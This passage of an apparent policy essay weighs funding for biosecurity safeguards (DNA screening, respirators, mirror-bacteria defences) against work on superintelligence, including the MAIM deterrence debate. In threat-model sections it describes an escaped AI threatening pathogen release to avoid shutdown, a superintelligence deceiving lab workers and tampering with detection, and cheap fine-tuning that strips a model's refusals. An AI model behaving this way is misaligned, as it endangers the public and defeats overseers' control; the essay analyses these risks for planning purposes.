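Screening acts before any of the pillars. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack says that his own company and other careful suppliers compare each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and investigate the customer and the intended use if something matches.

Many suppliers follow a common screening procedure through an industry body, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but nothing forces them to. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. Gammack wants a law that would bind such companies. The law would obviously help his own company, but the incentive to skip screening exists whether or not he would benefit.

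He also admits that the databases are less reliable when AI has redesigned a sequence so it no longer resembles the original, or when someone has split a dangerous design across several harmless-looking orders. Better software may help with both problems, but a law that only made today's checks compulsory would not.

Congress has still not extended the US rules beyond federally funded science, though NTI points out that a law to do so has already been drafted. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would have the Secretary of Commerce require suppliers to screen both orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). It would also create a place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to test screening tools. California is considering a similar law.

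*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress among the obstacles, but also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to American customers. That would partly answer the objection that a laboratory abroad could always fill the order.

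*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a target for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for printing it, to screen orders and customers by 2030. It also aims for 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and for attackers to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through. These targets do not measure present coverage. Monrad, Janika and Tessa work at Sentinel Bio, which funds this kind of work.

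Suppose that 80% of companies screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous one. Then 72% of companies would refuse it. An attacker who can try three companies chosen at random would still succeed 63% of the time. If 90% of companies screened, this would fall to 47%. If only 80% screened but the first refusal led the police to the attacker, it would fall to 28%. So a funder might achieve more by paying for a good reporting system than by signing up the next few companies.

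### Who becomes more dangerous with AI

Screening is most useful if many people are almost able to make a weapon and AI brings them closer. The best direct evidence about beginners comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading AI chatbots of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off.

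The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, and usually got further before giving up or running out of time. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than any single chatbot.

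This is good news, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect as large as a doubling of the odds. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find their own materials, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a beginner could do all this alone. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case.

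Richard Moulange, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on AI and biological misuse for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thinks people have focused too much on beginners. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that AI most helps attackers with intermediate expertise. Beginners will probably fail even with it, and the strongest state programmes can already make terrible weapons. A person with a doctorate in a related subject, or a state with limited expertise, may lack only a few skills that AI can supply.

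A small calculation shows why this could be so. Suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success:

| Attacker | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 |
| Partly skilled | 30% | 56% | 26 |
| Expert state programme | 99% | 99.7% | 0.7 |

On these figures, one partly skilled attacker adds as much danger as about 130 beginners. Beginners would add more danger in total if more than about 130 of them wanted to attack for every partly skilled person who did, but nobody knows that ratio.

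Moulange's evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites Anthropic's tests, in which people with doctorates gained little from a model released in early 2025 but did much better with one released late that year, though he says the samples were small. He also suspects that companies test beginners partly because students are cheaper to recruit than experts, which seems likely. It would be sensible for a funder to pay for a larger trial with skilled participants, and in the meantime not to assume that the result for beginners applies to everyone.

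If Moulange is right, screening DNA orders remains useful, because a partly skilled attacker may still need to buy DNA. But it would have to catch people with plausible jobs and real laboratories, so checking customers' credentials would be less effective than checking what they order and why.

### Mirror bacteria

The hardest case within biology is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image molecules and which nobody has yet made. Buterin admitted that his biological argument did not cover mirror life, which includes these bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by shape, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. This is true of animals and plants as well as people, so the bacterium might survive in soil, dust and forests all over the world. Snyder-Beattie compares the result to everybody living without an immune system.

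He is unsure how bad a release of mirror bacteria would be. If it happened tomorrow, he would put the chance of catastrophe above 10% but not necessarily above 80%. He used to think there was a 1–2% chance that mirror bacteria would cause human extinction. Almost all the scientists who work in the area now agree that nobody should make them, and he thinks this agreement has cut the risk by a factor of two to four, perhaps to 0.25%. That is the most hopeful end of the range his numbers imply, which runs from 0.25% to 1%.

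Medicine might offer little protection. Snyder-Beattie estimates that all the antibiotics the United States produces, including those for farm animals, would cover about 10% of its population. People would probably have to take them every day for life, because patients without working immune systems often die even when doctors treat their infections, so an interruption in production could be fatal. A vaccine would need a different design from the mRNA vaccines that worked against Covid.

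Filters don't depend on the immune system, so physical protection might still work. But the bacteria would come from the surroundings as well as from other people, so often only the wearer's own mask would filter them. That would reduce exposure 100-fold instead of 10,000-fold. Snyder-Beattie thinks this has a decent chance of being enough. If it weren't, people would need stronger masks or a filtered air supply, and he thinks they might improvise the latter from vacuum cleaners. Clean buildings would be essential. Laboratories already keep mice without immune systems alive with plastic enclosures, air filters and careful handling, though protecting a country this way is a very different task.

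Survivors would also need food if crops died. Snyder-Beattie's team considered the most extreme case, in which every crop dies at the worst time of year and none ever grows again. They concluded that the United States could still feed its people by growing edible bacteria on natural gas. This would take about 15% of its gas, 6% of its electricity and roughly $500 billion of new factories, while people lived on some 18 months of stored food and animal feed. Wiblin doubted that a government could reorganise so quickly. Many European countries have only about six months of stored food, and poorer countries may have much less.

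The claim that nothing would work is therefore unproven even here, but the defences would be desperate. Prevention looks much better. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate that making a mirror bacterium would cost about $500 million and need exceptional scientists, whereas the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $3 million a year on its chemical and biological weapons. Moulange says people usually expect the technology to be at least ten years away, though AI could shorten that. Scientists still have to agree how much of the preliminary research to rule out, since any of it that goes ahead would leave a future attacker with less to do.

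### How each safeguard fares against each threat

The table below gives a rough rating of how much harm each safeguard could prevent if people had it ready and used it. "Strong" means most of the harm, "some" means a worthwhile share, and "little" means hardly any. "Unknown" means the evidence is too thin to choose a rating. Mirror bacteria have their own row because they would be about equally hard to stop no matter who released them.

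| Threat | DNA screening | Respirators | Protected buildings | Early detection | Medical countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural outbreaks and accidents | Little: there is usually no suspicious order to refuse | Strong: the likeliest pandemics spread through the air | Some: fewer people catch the disease indoors | Some: doctors notice most outbreaks anyway | Strong: nobody has designed the disease to resist them |
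| Lone attackers and small groups | Some: many would have to buy DNA | Strong: filters work on unfamiliar pathogens | Some: they add to what masks do | Some: it helps most if symptoms come late | Some: they may work, but only after months |
| States | Little: a state can make its own DNA | Some: war could disrupt delivery | Some: they may fail if the power does | Some: it could reveal a hidden attack | Little: weapons designers try to defeat them |
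| AI short of superintelligence | Some: the AI still needs physical materials | Some: it could also use drones or cyberattacks | Some: cyberattacks could cut the power | Unknown: AI could help to hide a pathogen or to find it | Unknown: AI could speed up both weapons and cures |
| Mirror bacteria | Unknown: nobody knows how an attacker would make them | Some: 100-fold filtering may be enough | Unknown: essential, but untested on this scale | Little: dying forests and animals would be obvious | Little: there are far too few antibiotics |
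| Superintelligence | Little: it could find another source or another weapon | Little: it could attack in other ways | Little: it could attack in other ways | Little: it could tamper with the results | Little: it could release new diseases faster than people cure them |

No row is strong throughout. Respirators do best overall. Screening does well in only two rows, but there it can stop an attack before anyone falls ill, whereas a respirator helps only once the disease is spreading.

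The last row is the most disputed. Moulange complains that stories of AI takeover skip too many steps. He argues that even a superintelligence would need DNA, a laboratory and people to work in it, and that slightly older AI models might be good enough to recognise its orders as dangerous. But this doesn't show that such obstacles would stop it. He himself notes that many scientists in the Soviet weapons programme did not know what they were working on, and a superintelligence might deceive people in the same way.

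The argument is stronger for the row above mirror bacteria. Snyder-Beattie's interview describes an AI that has escaped from its makers but is not vastly cleverer than humans, and expects rival companies to build something more powerful soon. It might try to start a pandemic even with a small chance of success, and better defences would lower that chance. An AI that had stockpiled a pathogen could also threaten to release it if people tried to shut the AI down, much as a state deters its enemies with nuclear weapons. People with masks and clean buildings would have less reason to give in.

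Snyder-Beattie disagrees with people who would leave biological defence to a friendly AI. He argues that designing a pathogen is mostly a matter of information, while protecting a population means manufacturing hundreds of millions of objects, so a hostile AI could attack before even a more intelligent friendly one had the defences ready. If he is right, the masks need to be stockpiled before either AI exists.

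### What a stockpile of respirators would be worth

Suppose a funder is considering the 30 million respirators for American workers, at the team's upper figure of $500 million including delivery. The calculation needs five more assumptions, most of them guesses:

- The chance of a pandemic that threatens human survival is 2% over 50 years, the middle of Snyder-Beattie's range if a lifetime means 50 years. That is 0.4% over the next ten.
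- Without the masks, such a pandemic would kill 200 million of the 340 million people in the United States.
- There is a 25% chance that the masks arrive in time, that people wear them properly and that they stop this particular disease.
- If all that happens, power, water and food supplies keep running, and half of those 200 million people survive.
- Superintelligence arrives after ten years and either kills everyone or makes the masks unnecessary.

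The stockpile then saves an expected 100,000 lives (0.4% × 25% × 100 million). How many years those people gain depends on *b*, the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. If it does, they live for another five years on average, because the pandemic could come at any time in the ten years. If it doesn't, they might live for another 40.

| b | Average years gained per life saved | Total years of life | Cost per year of life |
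|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 4 million | $125 |
| 60% | 19 | 1.9 million | $263 |
| 100% | 5 | 500,000 | $1,000 |

American health economists often consider $100,000 a fair price for a year of healthy life. By that standard, the US government should buy the masks even if it is certain that everyone will die in ten years, because it would pay only $1,000 for each year of healthy life. If superintelligence killed everyone after only three years, the price would rise to about $11,000, which is still acceptable. So expecting superintelligence to kill everyone three to ten years from now is not a reason to forgo the masks.

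The answer is different for a donor who could instead save a year of life for $100 through global health programmes. For this donor, the masks cost slightly too much even when b is 0%. If the donor uses 3%, the top of Snyder-Beattie's range, the price falls to $83 and the masks become the better choice, but only while b is below about 19%. The adviser's objection deserves serious attention here, because a fairly modest belief in doom would change the donor's choice.

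The calculation leaves out future generations, whose survival would add a benefit that shrinks in proportion to 1 − b. It also leaves out milder pandemics. Snyder-Beattie cites an even chance of one at least as bad as Covid within 25 years, or about 24% within ten years. If the masks saved 50,000 Americans in such a pandemic, they would add about 12,000 expected lives saved to the 100,000. Slower AI progress would also strengthen the case for masks, because the masks would be useful for longer and biological risk would have more time to grow.

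The government's verdict depends mainly on two guesses, the 0.4% chance of the pandemic and the 25% chance that the masks work. If b is 100% and both guesses are ten times too high, the purchase only just breaks even. Little can be done to check the first guess, but the second is easier to check, because a few hundred power and water workers could wear the masks for several full weeks while researchers measured how well they sealed. This trial would cost little compared with $500 million, and a cautious funder could pay for it before ordering the other 30 million.

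## Dividing resources among threat levels

Buying 30 million respirators would cost up to $500 million, money that could otherwise fund other work, including efforts to keep a hostile superintelligence from arising. A funder who finds both worthwhile needs a way to divide the money. Proposed rules include starting with the worst threat, starting with the soonest, buying the largest reduction in risk for the money, favouring measures that help against several threats, and guaranteeing every threat level a minimum. Each rule is sensible in some circumstances but leads to bad choices in others.

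### Worst threat first

People who want to neglect partial safeguards usually reason that humanity can recover from most disasters but not from an existential catastrophe, so the money should go wherever that catastrophe is most likely.

Its best-known relative is maxipok, which Nick Bostrom defended in a 2013 paper as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for the good. The name is a contraction of its advice, which is to maximise the probability that things turn out OK, meaning that no existential catastrophe happens.

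A funder who follows maxipok tries to lower the total chance of existential catastrophe from every source, which doesn't always mean putting the worst threat first. If a grant against engineered pandemics would lower that total more than the same grant spent on superintelligence, the funder would choose the pandemic grant. Maxipok doesn't count the harm from lesser disasters in itself, so a pandemic that killed 50 million people would matter only to the extent that it made an existential catastrophe more likely.

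Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that maxipok can be wrong even for people who care mainly about the distant future. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the value of the future if people do avoid it. An action that changes these to P′ and K′ adds

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, which is the only part that Maxipok counts. The second is the gain or loss from changing the future people would have if they survived.

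Forethought imagines a world in which small terrorist groups have weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also be more authoritarian and less diverse, making the future permanently 5% less valuable. If K, the value of the future, is 100, the world government adds 1 by preventing extinction and subtracts 5 by making the future worse. Someone following maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would still choose the world government.

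The 5% is an assumption, of course. If the world government made the future less than 1% worse, it would be the better choice.

Bostrom defends maxipok by arguing that the likely futures are mostly either very good or very bad. He suggests that any sufficiently good civilisation might gradually approach the best possible one. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this assumption Dichotomy. If it is true, small improvements to a surviving civilisation hardly matter, because that civilisation would turn out nearly the same without them. But a permanent dictator might learn what was good and not care, as Forethought points out, or might avoid finding out. Different groups might also divide the future's resources and use them very differently. Middling futures therefore seem quite possible, and maxipok is a poor guide to judging a safeguard that would permanently affect who holds power.

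Most partial safeguards, such as stockpiled masks, don't help anyone become a dictator, though a detection system that tracked everybody's movements might. Forethought suggests that major international laws could include clauses requiring governments to renew them. A funder could likewise ask for an expiry date on any safeguard that gives officials new powers.

Putting the worst threat first can also fail because the extra money makes no difference to that threat, or because other funders have already paid for the best work.

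### Soonest threat first

Someone who puts the soonest threat first can argue that people must survive it to face any later one. In a few years, funders will also know more about the later threat and may have better tools against it. Putting the soonest threat first suits those who care most about people alive today, or who trust their successors to act in time.

Governments and companies already do something like this. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) writes that societies usually allow innovation and fix problems as they appear, which he thinks works well on the whole. Asbestos and leaded petrol did a great deal of harm, but for each such case, existing institutions largely overcame the early problems of thousands of other innovations. He expects the same approach to work well for AI in the short term.

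Nielsen thinks it is much harder to defend after that, because it relies on dangers growing slowly enough for institutions to adapt. Experts can miss a sudden change. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also worries that AI will help someone find a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easily made technology that could kill nearly everyone, before anyone has prepared a defence.

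The rule of dealing with the earliest threat first goes wrong when a later threat takes longer to prepare for. Suppose terrorists could release an engineered virus from next year, and a superintelligence could arrive in ten years. If a stockpile of masks takes two years to build and the research needed to control a superintelligence takes nine, the research must begin within a year. A funder who waited until the virus was under control would start the research too late. It is better to order the work by the latest date each project can start and still finish in time, which is the date of the threat minus the time the work takes.

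Nielsen's argument also counts against the idea that the weaker threats are only an interim problem. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, whether or not the AI stayed under control. A company could make its own model refuse to help with weapons, but someone else could remove that limit or build a similar model without it. He cites an experiment by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone making pandemic agents. If Nielsen is right, DNA screening and masks could still be useful after researchers solved alignment, unless a friendly superintelligence dealt with human attackers.

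### The greatest reduction in risk for the money

The most natural rule for a funder comparing grants is to estimate how much each would lower the risk, divide that by its cost and fund the grants with the highest results. But the ranking changes as the money is spent, because the cheapest and easiest work is usually done first.

Suppose the weaker threat carries a 4% risk of catastrophe and the stronger one 16%, and every 20 units of money spent on a threat halves that threat's risk. The risks are small enough to add, so the total risk before any spending is about 20%.

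| Budget | Spent on stronger threat | Spent on weaker threat | Stronger risk left | Weaker risk left | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 16% | 1% | 17% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.5% | 4% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 70 | 30 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 2.8% | 0.7% | 3.5% |

With 40 units, the funder should spend everything on the stronger threat. The first 20 units take 8 percentage points off it and the next 20 take off another 4, while the first 20 spent on the weaker threat would take off only 2. After 40 units the two risks are equal at 4%, so any further money should be shared equally. A budget of 100 units leaves 60 to share, which gives 70 to the stronger threat and 30 to the weaker. The total is then about 2.8%, compared with 4.5% if the funder neglects the weaker threat. (Multiplying the chances of surviving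 each threat, instead of adding the risks, leads to the same split in both cases.)

Neglecting the weaker threat is therefore right only when money is short. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues similarly conclude that spreading money over all the layers of defence against a single threat tends to be best only for someone with a large total budget.

Funders should divide resources according to what everyone spends, not just their own budgets. Suppose others have already spent 60 units on the stronger threat and none on the weaker, leaving a remaining risk of 2% from the stronger and 4% from the weaker. A new funder with 20 units should then spend them all on the weaker threat, which cuts the total risk from 6% to 4%. Spending them on the stronger threat would only cut it to 5%. It therefore matters whether biology is more neglected than AI, as Ajeya believes.

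Noisy estimates are the rule's main weakness. Suppose 20 grants are equally good, but the funder's estimate of each is typically three times too high or too low (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The grant that looks best will typically look about eight times as good as it is, because it is the one the funder has overestimated most. The rule can also favour work whose results are easy to count, such as masks delivered, over a treaty campaign whose effects nobody can measure. A funder can reduce both problems by trusting rough estimates less and by asking whether a grant would still be the best choice if its estimate fell by half.

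### What the argument for neglect needs

The example assumes that money reduces both threats equally easily, but an adviser who calls superintelligence uncounterable seems to deny this. If nothing can reduce the stronger threat, every unit should go to the weaker one, where spending 100 units cuts the threat from 4% to about 0.1%. So if the adviser is right that the worst threat is unstoppable, that is a reason to make the screening grant, although the adviser gave it as a reason to refuse.

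The argument for neglect therefore holds only if defences cannot stop the worst threat but other work, such as keeping it from arising, can reduce it. The adviser doesn't have to be very optimistic about that work. Because the stronger threat starts out four times as large, the first unit should go to it unless halving it costs more than four times as much as halving the weaker threat. On these figures, an adviser who thinks 60 units would halve the risk from superintelligence can still argue for spending the first money on it, but one who thinks it would take 200 can't.

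### Measures that help at several levels, and a minimum for each

A funder who doesn't trust any ranking of the threats might look for measures that help against several. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend some of these. Restricting access to dangerous information could hinder many kinds of malicious group. Preventing regional wars could also help, because such wars make countries less willing to cooperate against other threats.

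The idea is popular in writing on national AI policy. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares six broad strategies and lists "no-regret steps" that could serve as a foundation for any of them. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes a similar case for resilience, treating AI competition as a marathon in which accidents and misuse count against the gains. According to RAND's summary of Jackson's findings, resilience mainly protects companies' profits if AI causes few problems, but if failures spread through infrastructure and supply chains, the ability to recover could decide whether some organisations or even countries survive.

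A measure that reduces both risks can still do less good than one that reduces only the larger risk, though. In the budget example, cutting both risks by a tenth would remove 2 percentage points, which is as much as halving the weaker threat would remove but only a quarter of what halving the stronger one would. A funder who always preferred the broad measure would miss the better grant. Whether a measure is "no-regret" can also be a matter of opinion, since money spent on a mildly useful measure can't be spent on a very useful one.

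Guaranteeing each threat level a minimum share of resources is another way to allow for bad estimates. It also keeps a few experts working on every level, so that somebody notices if a danger grows. It accepts a slightly worse result if the estimates are right, to avoid a much worse one if they are wrong.

With 40 units, reserving 10 for the weaker threat leaves a total risk of about 8.5%, compared with 8% if everything goes to the other threat. But if the weaker threat is really 16%, spending everything on the other threat leaves a total risk of 20%, while reserving the 10 units lowers it to 17%. The funder gives up half a point if the original estimate is right and gains three points if the weaker threat is 16%, so reserving the 10 units is better than reserving none if the chance of the higher figure is more than about 14%.

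Minimums fail when there are too many of them. The threat-level table had six rows, so a minimum of 10 units for each would take 60, more than the whole budget. Minimums also waste money if the funder sets them for methods instead of threats. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against paying for a futile response, but a minimum for "defence against superintelligence" might be spent on one. A minimum for "superintelligence" could be spent on prevention instead.

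### When budgets do not compete

All these calculations assume that money withheld from work on one threat goes to work on the other, which often isn't true. If a health ministry turns down a plan for masks, the money will probably go to hospitals, not to research on controlling AI. A virologist who loses a biosecurity grant may return to ordinary virology. A private foundation with no restrictions on its giving comes much closer to meeting this assumption.

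Suppose a funder refuses a 20-unit safeguard that would have cut the risk from the weaker threat from 4% to 2%, and only 4 of those units go to work on the stronger threat instead. Those 4 units reduce the risk from the stronger threat by about 2.1 percentage points, barely more than the 2 points the safeguard would have achieved. If fewer than 4 units are redirected, refusing the safeguard leaves people in more danger. So even where the figures strongly favour spending on the stronger threat, an adviser who says that the money "could be spent on preventing superintelligence" should be able to name who would spend it that way.

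Safeguards can also draw on separate budgets if they need money at different times. A factory may be able to make masks this year, while a campaign for a treaty can use little extra money until negotiations begin. The funder can pay for the masks now and use later income for the campaign, as long as that income is reasonably certain.

Safeguards with separate budgets can still compete for other resources. A legislature passes few bills on science in a year, and a minister may be willing to argue for only one. Experienced managers and people who understand both biology and AI are scarce too. A safeguard can also displace prevention if officials treat it as a substitute. In other cases, one measure helps another to pass, for example when a modest screening law gives officials the staff and experience to enforce a stricter one. The funder can find out which is happening by asking the officials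 and organisations involved what they would drop if the grant went ahead.

### People alive now and future generations

Funders also disagree about whose lives they are trying to protect. Suppose two grants cost the same. One lowers the chance of a pandemic that would kill 50 million people by 2 percentage points. The other lowers the chance that a superintelligence kills all 8 billion people by a hundredth of a point. If one such pandemic in a thousand would lead to extinction, the grants compare like this:

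| Grant | Expected lives saved among people alive now | Reduction in the chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 1 million | 0.002 points |
| Superintelligence | 800,000 | 0.01 points |

A funder concerned with people now alive should choose the pandemic grant. The superintelligence grant does five times as much for long-run survival, so a funder concerned with future generations should choose that one. But concern for people now alive does not always favour the grant against the weaker threat. A superintelligence could kill everyone now living, so if the superintelligence grant lowered the chance of that by 0.0125 points, slightly more than it does, it would save as many of them as the pandemic grant.

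Many funders care about both present and future people and don't know how to weigh them. They could put a value on each future life and add everything up, but then even a small degree of belief that future people count equally will determine almost every decision. Some funders accept this, while others take it as a sign that the method is flawed.

A funder could instead divide the budget in proportion to their confidence in each view and spend each part on what is best under that view. If they split the money evenly between the two grants, and half the money buys half the benefit, they would save 900,000 lives in expectation and reduce the chance of extinction by 0.006 points. This keeps one view from determining all the spending, but it can miss a good compromise. A third grant, perhaps for masks that would also help against an AI's pathogen, might save 950,000 lives and reduce the chance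 of extinction by 0.008 points. It would not be the top choice under either view, but it does better than the even split on both measures. A funder who is unsure which view is right should look for grants like this before dividing the money.

### Deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a different response to each kind of threat: deterrence between the great powers, nonproliferation to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which means using AI to strengthen a country's economy and armed forces. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

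*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the deterrence part of its three-part plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one country made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The plan therefore fits the advice to prevent a threat that nobody could defend against and to use partial safeguards against other threats. The plan does not set a budget, but its parts compete for money less than an adviser might suppose because they draw largely on different agencies.

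MAIM and nonproliferation can still conflict. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who wants MAIM to work should not want AI companies to reach the highest level of computer security, because rivals need to be able to see what the companies are doing and disrupt it. Nonproliferation requires the same companies to protect their models from theft. Both aims can be met only if the security stops criminals but not the intelligence services of a major power. Supporters of both would therefore want a partial safeguard that fails against the most capable attackers, which may be very hard to build.

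The best-known criticism is *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in which RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assess the plan's proposals, particularly MAIM. They argue that the threat might not deter anyone, because a country that ignores it loses at worst the AI programme it would lose by giving in. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote this passage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warn that a government with poor intelligence might attack too early.

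Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race creates the danger of early attacks, and that agreed warnings, inspections and gradual escalation would reduce that danger. They add that MAIM could be useful even if it didn't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might avoid the riskiest methods. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes MAIM another partial safeguard. If the plan was meant to prevent an uncounterable threat, slowing that threat down achieves much less.

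Another dispute is whether anyone could act in time. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal to enforce a ban on advanced AI development, by airstrike if necessary. Such a proposal assumes that outsiders can see AI approaching a dangerous level and that attacking then would prevent smarter-than-human systems. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest acting when a country hands AI research over completely to AI systems. David Abecassis objected that superintelligence might follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months to years.

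Delaney, who had helped to write an earlier critique, estimated the probability of each step in the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is about 25%. These are one person's guesses, but even 80% for each step would give only 51%. A government that relied on MAIM alone would therefore have roughly an even chance, or less, of stopping the worst threat.

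Whether MAIM would be good if it happened depends partly on values. Delaney points out that people disagree about how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without a long delay, and how good a future shared with China would be. Supporters of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, while supporters of an American race might want them hardened against attack. He finds some measures worthwhile on either view, including research on verifying agreements and on alignment, so a funder who can't settle the dispute could start with those.

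Some of the critics would put resilience first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Both approaches make sense against rival states and moderately capable AI systems. But a country could not ride out a superintelligence that was hostile and impossible to counter, so the resilience plans also need a way to prevent one. The mutual restraint Mazarr proposes might do that if both countries kept their promises.

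### When to revise the split

The funder should write down in advance which events would change the division of money. People who wait for an event before deciding what it means can usually find a reason to carry on as before, as OpenAI's staff did after the alarm in June 2026. These triggers would suit a funder who supports both DNA screening or masks and work on superintelligence:

- **AI systems begin to run AI research without human direction.** If superintelligence could follow within months or years, the funder should stop paying for safeguards that would take longer than that to build, and speed up any that are nearly ready.
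- **The United States and China agree to slow AI development, and inspectors can check that they do.** Human attackers and weaker AI systems then have more years in which to cause a disaster, so defences against them deserve more money. Work on keeping the agreement alive may deserve more too.
- **A trial changes the estimate of what a safeguard does.** If power workers can't keep their masks sealed for a full week, the money should go to a better mask or to another safeguard.
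- **Another large funder arrives or leaves.** When a government starts buying masks, a private donor's next dollar may do more good elsewhere.

Small changes in the estimates don't justify changing the split. In the example with 100 units, if the stronger threat doubled from 16% to 32%, the best split would move only from 70 and 30 to 80 and 20. A funder who kept the original split would face a total risk of about 4.2% instead of 4%. A tenfold fall in the stronger threat would matter much more, because it would shift 33 units to the weaker one. The six-monthly review of the threat-level table should catch most gradual changes, and a trigger would prompt an extra review.

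Cutting a programme is also easier than restarting it. A stockpile of masks lasts for about 20 years with little attention, but a team that watches sewage for new pathogens will find other jobs within months of losing its grant, and a replacement team might need years to become as good. The funder should therefore want stronger evidence before closing such a team than before pausing a purchase, and can keep a small team going at low cost while the evidence is unclear.
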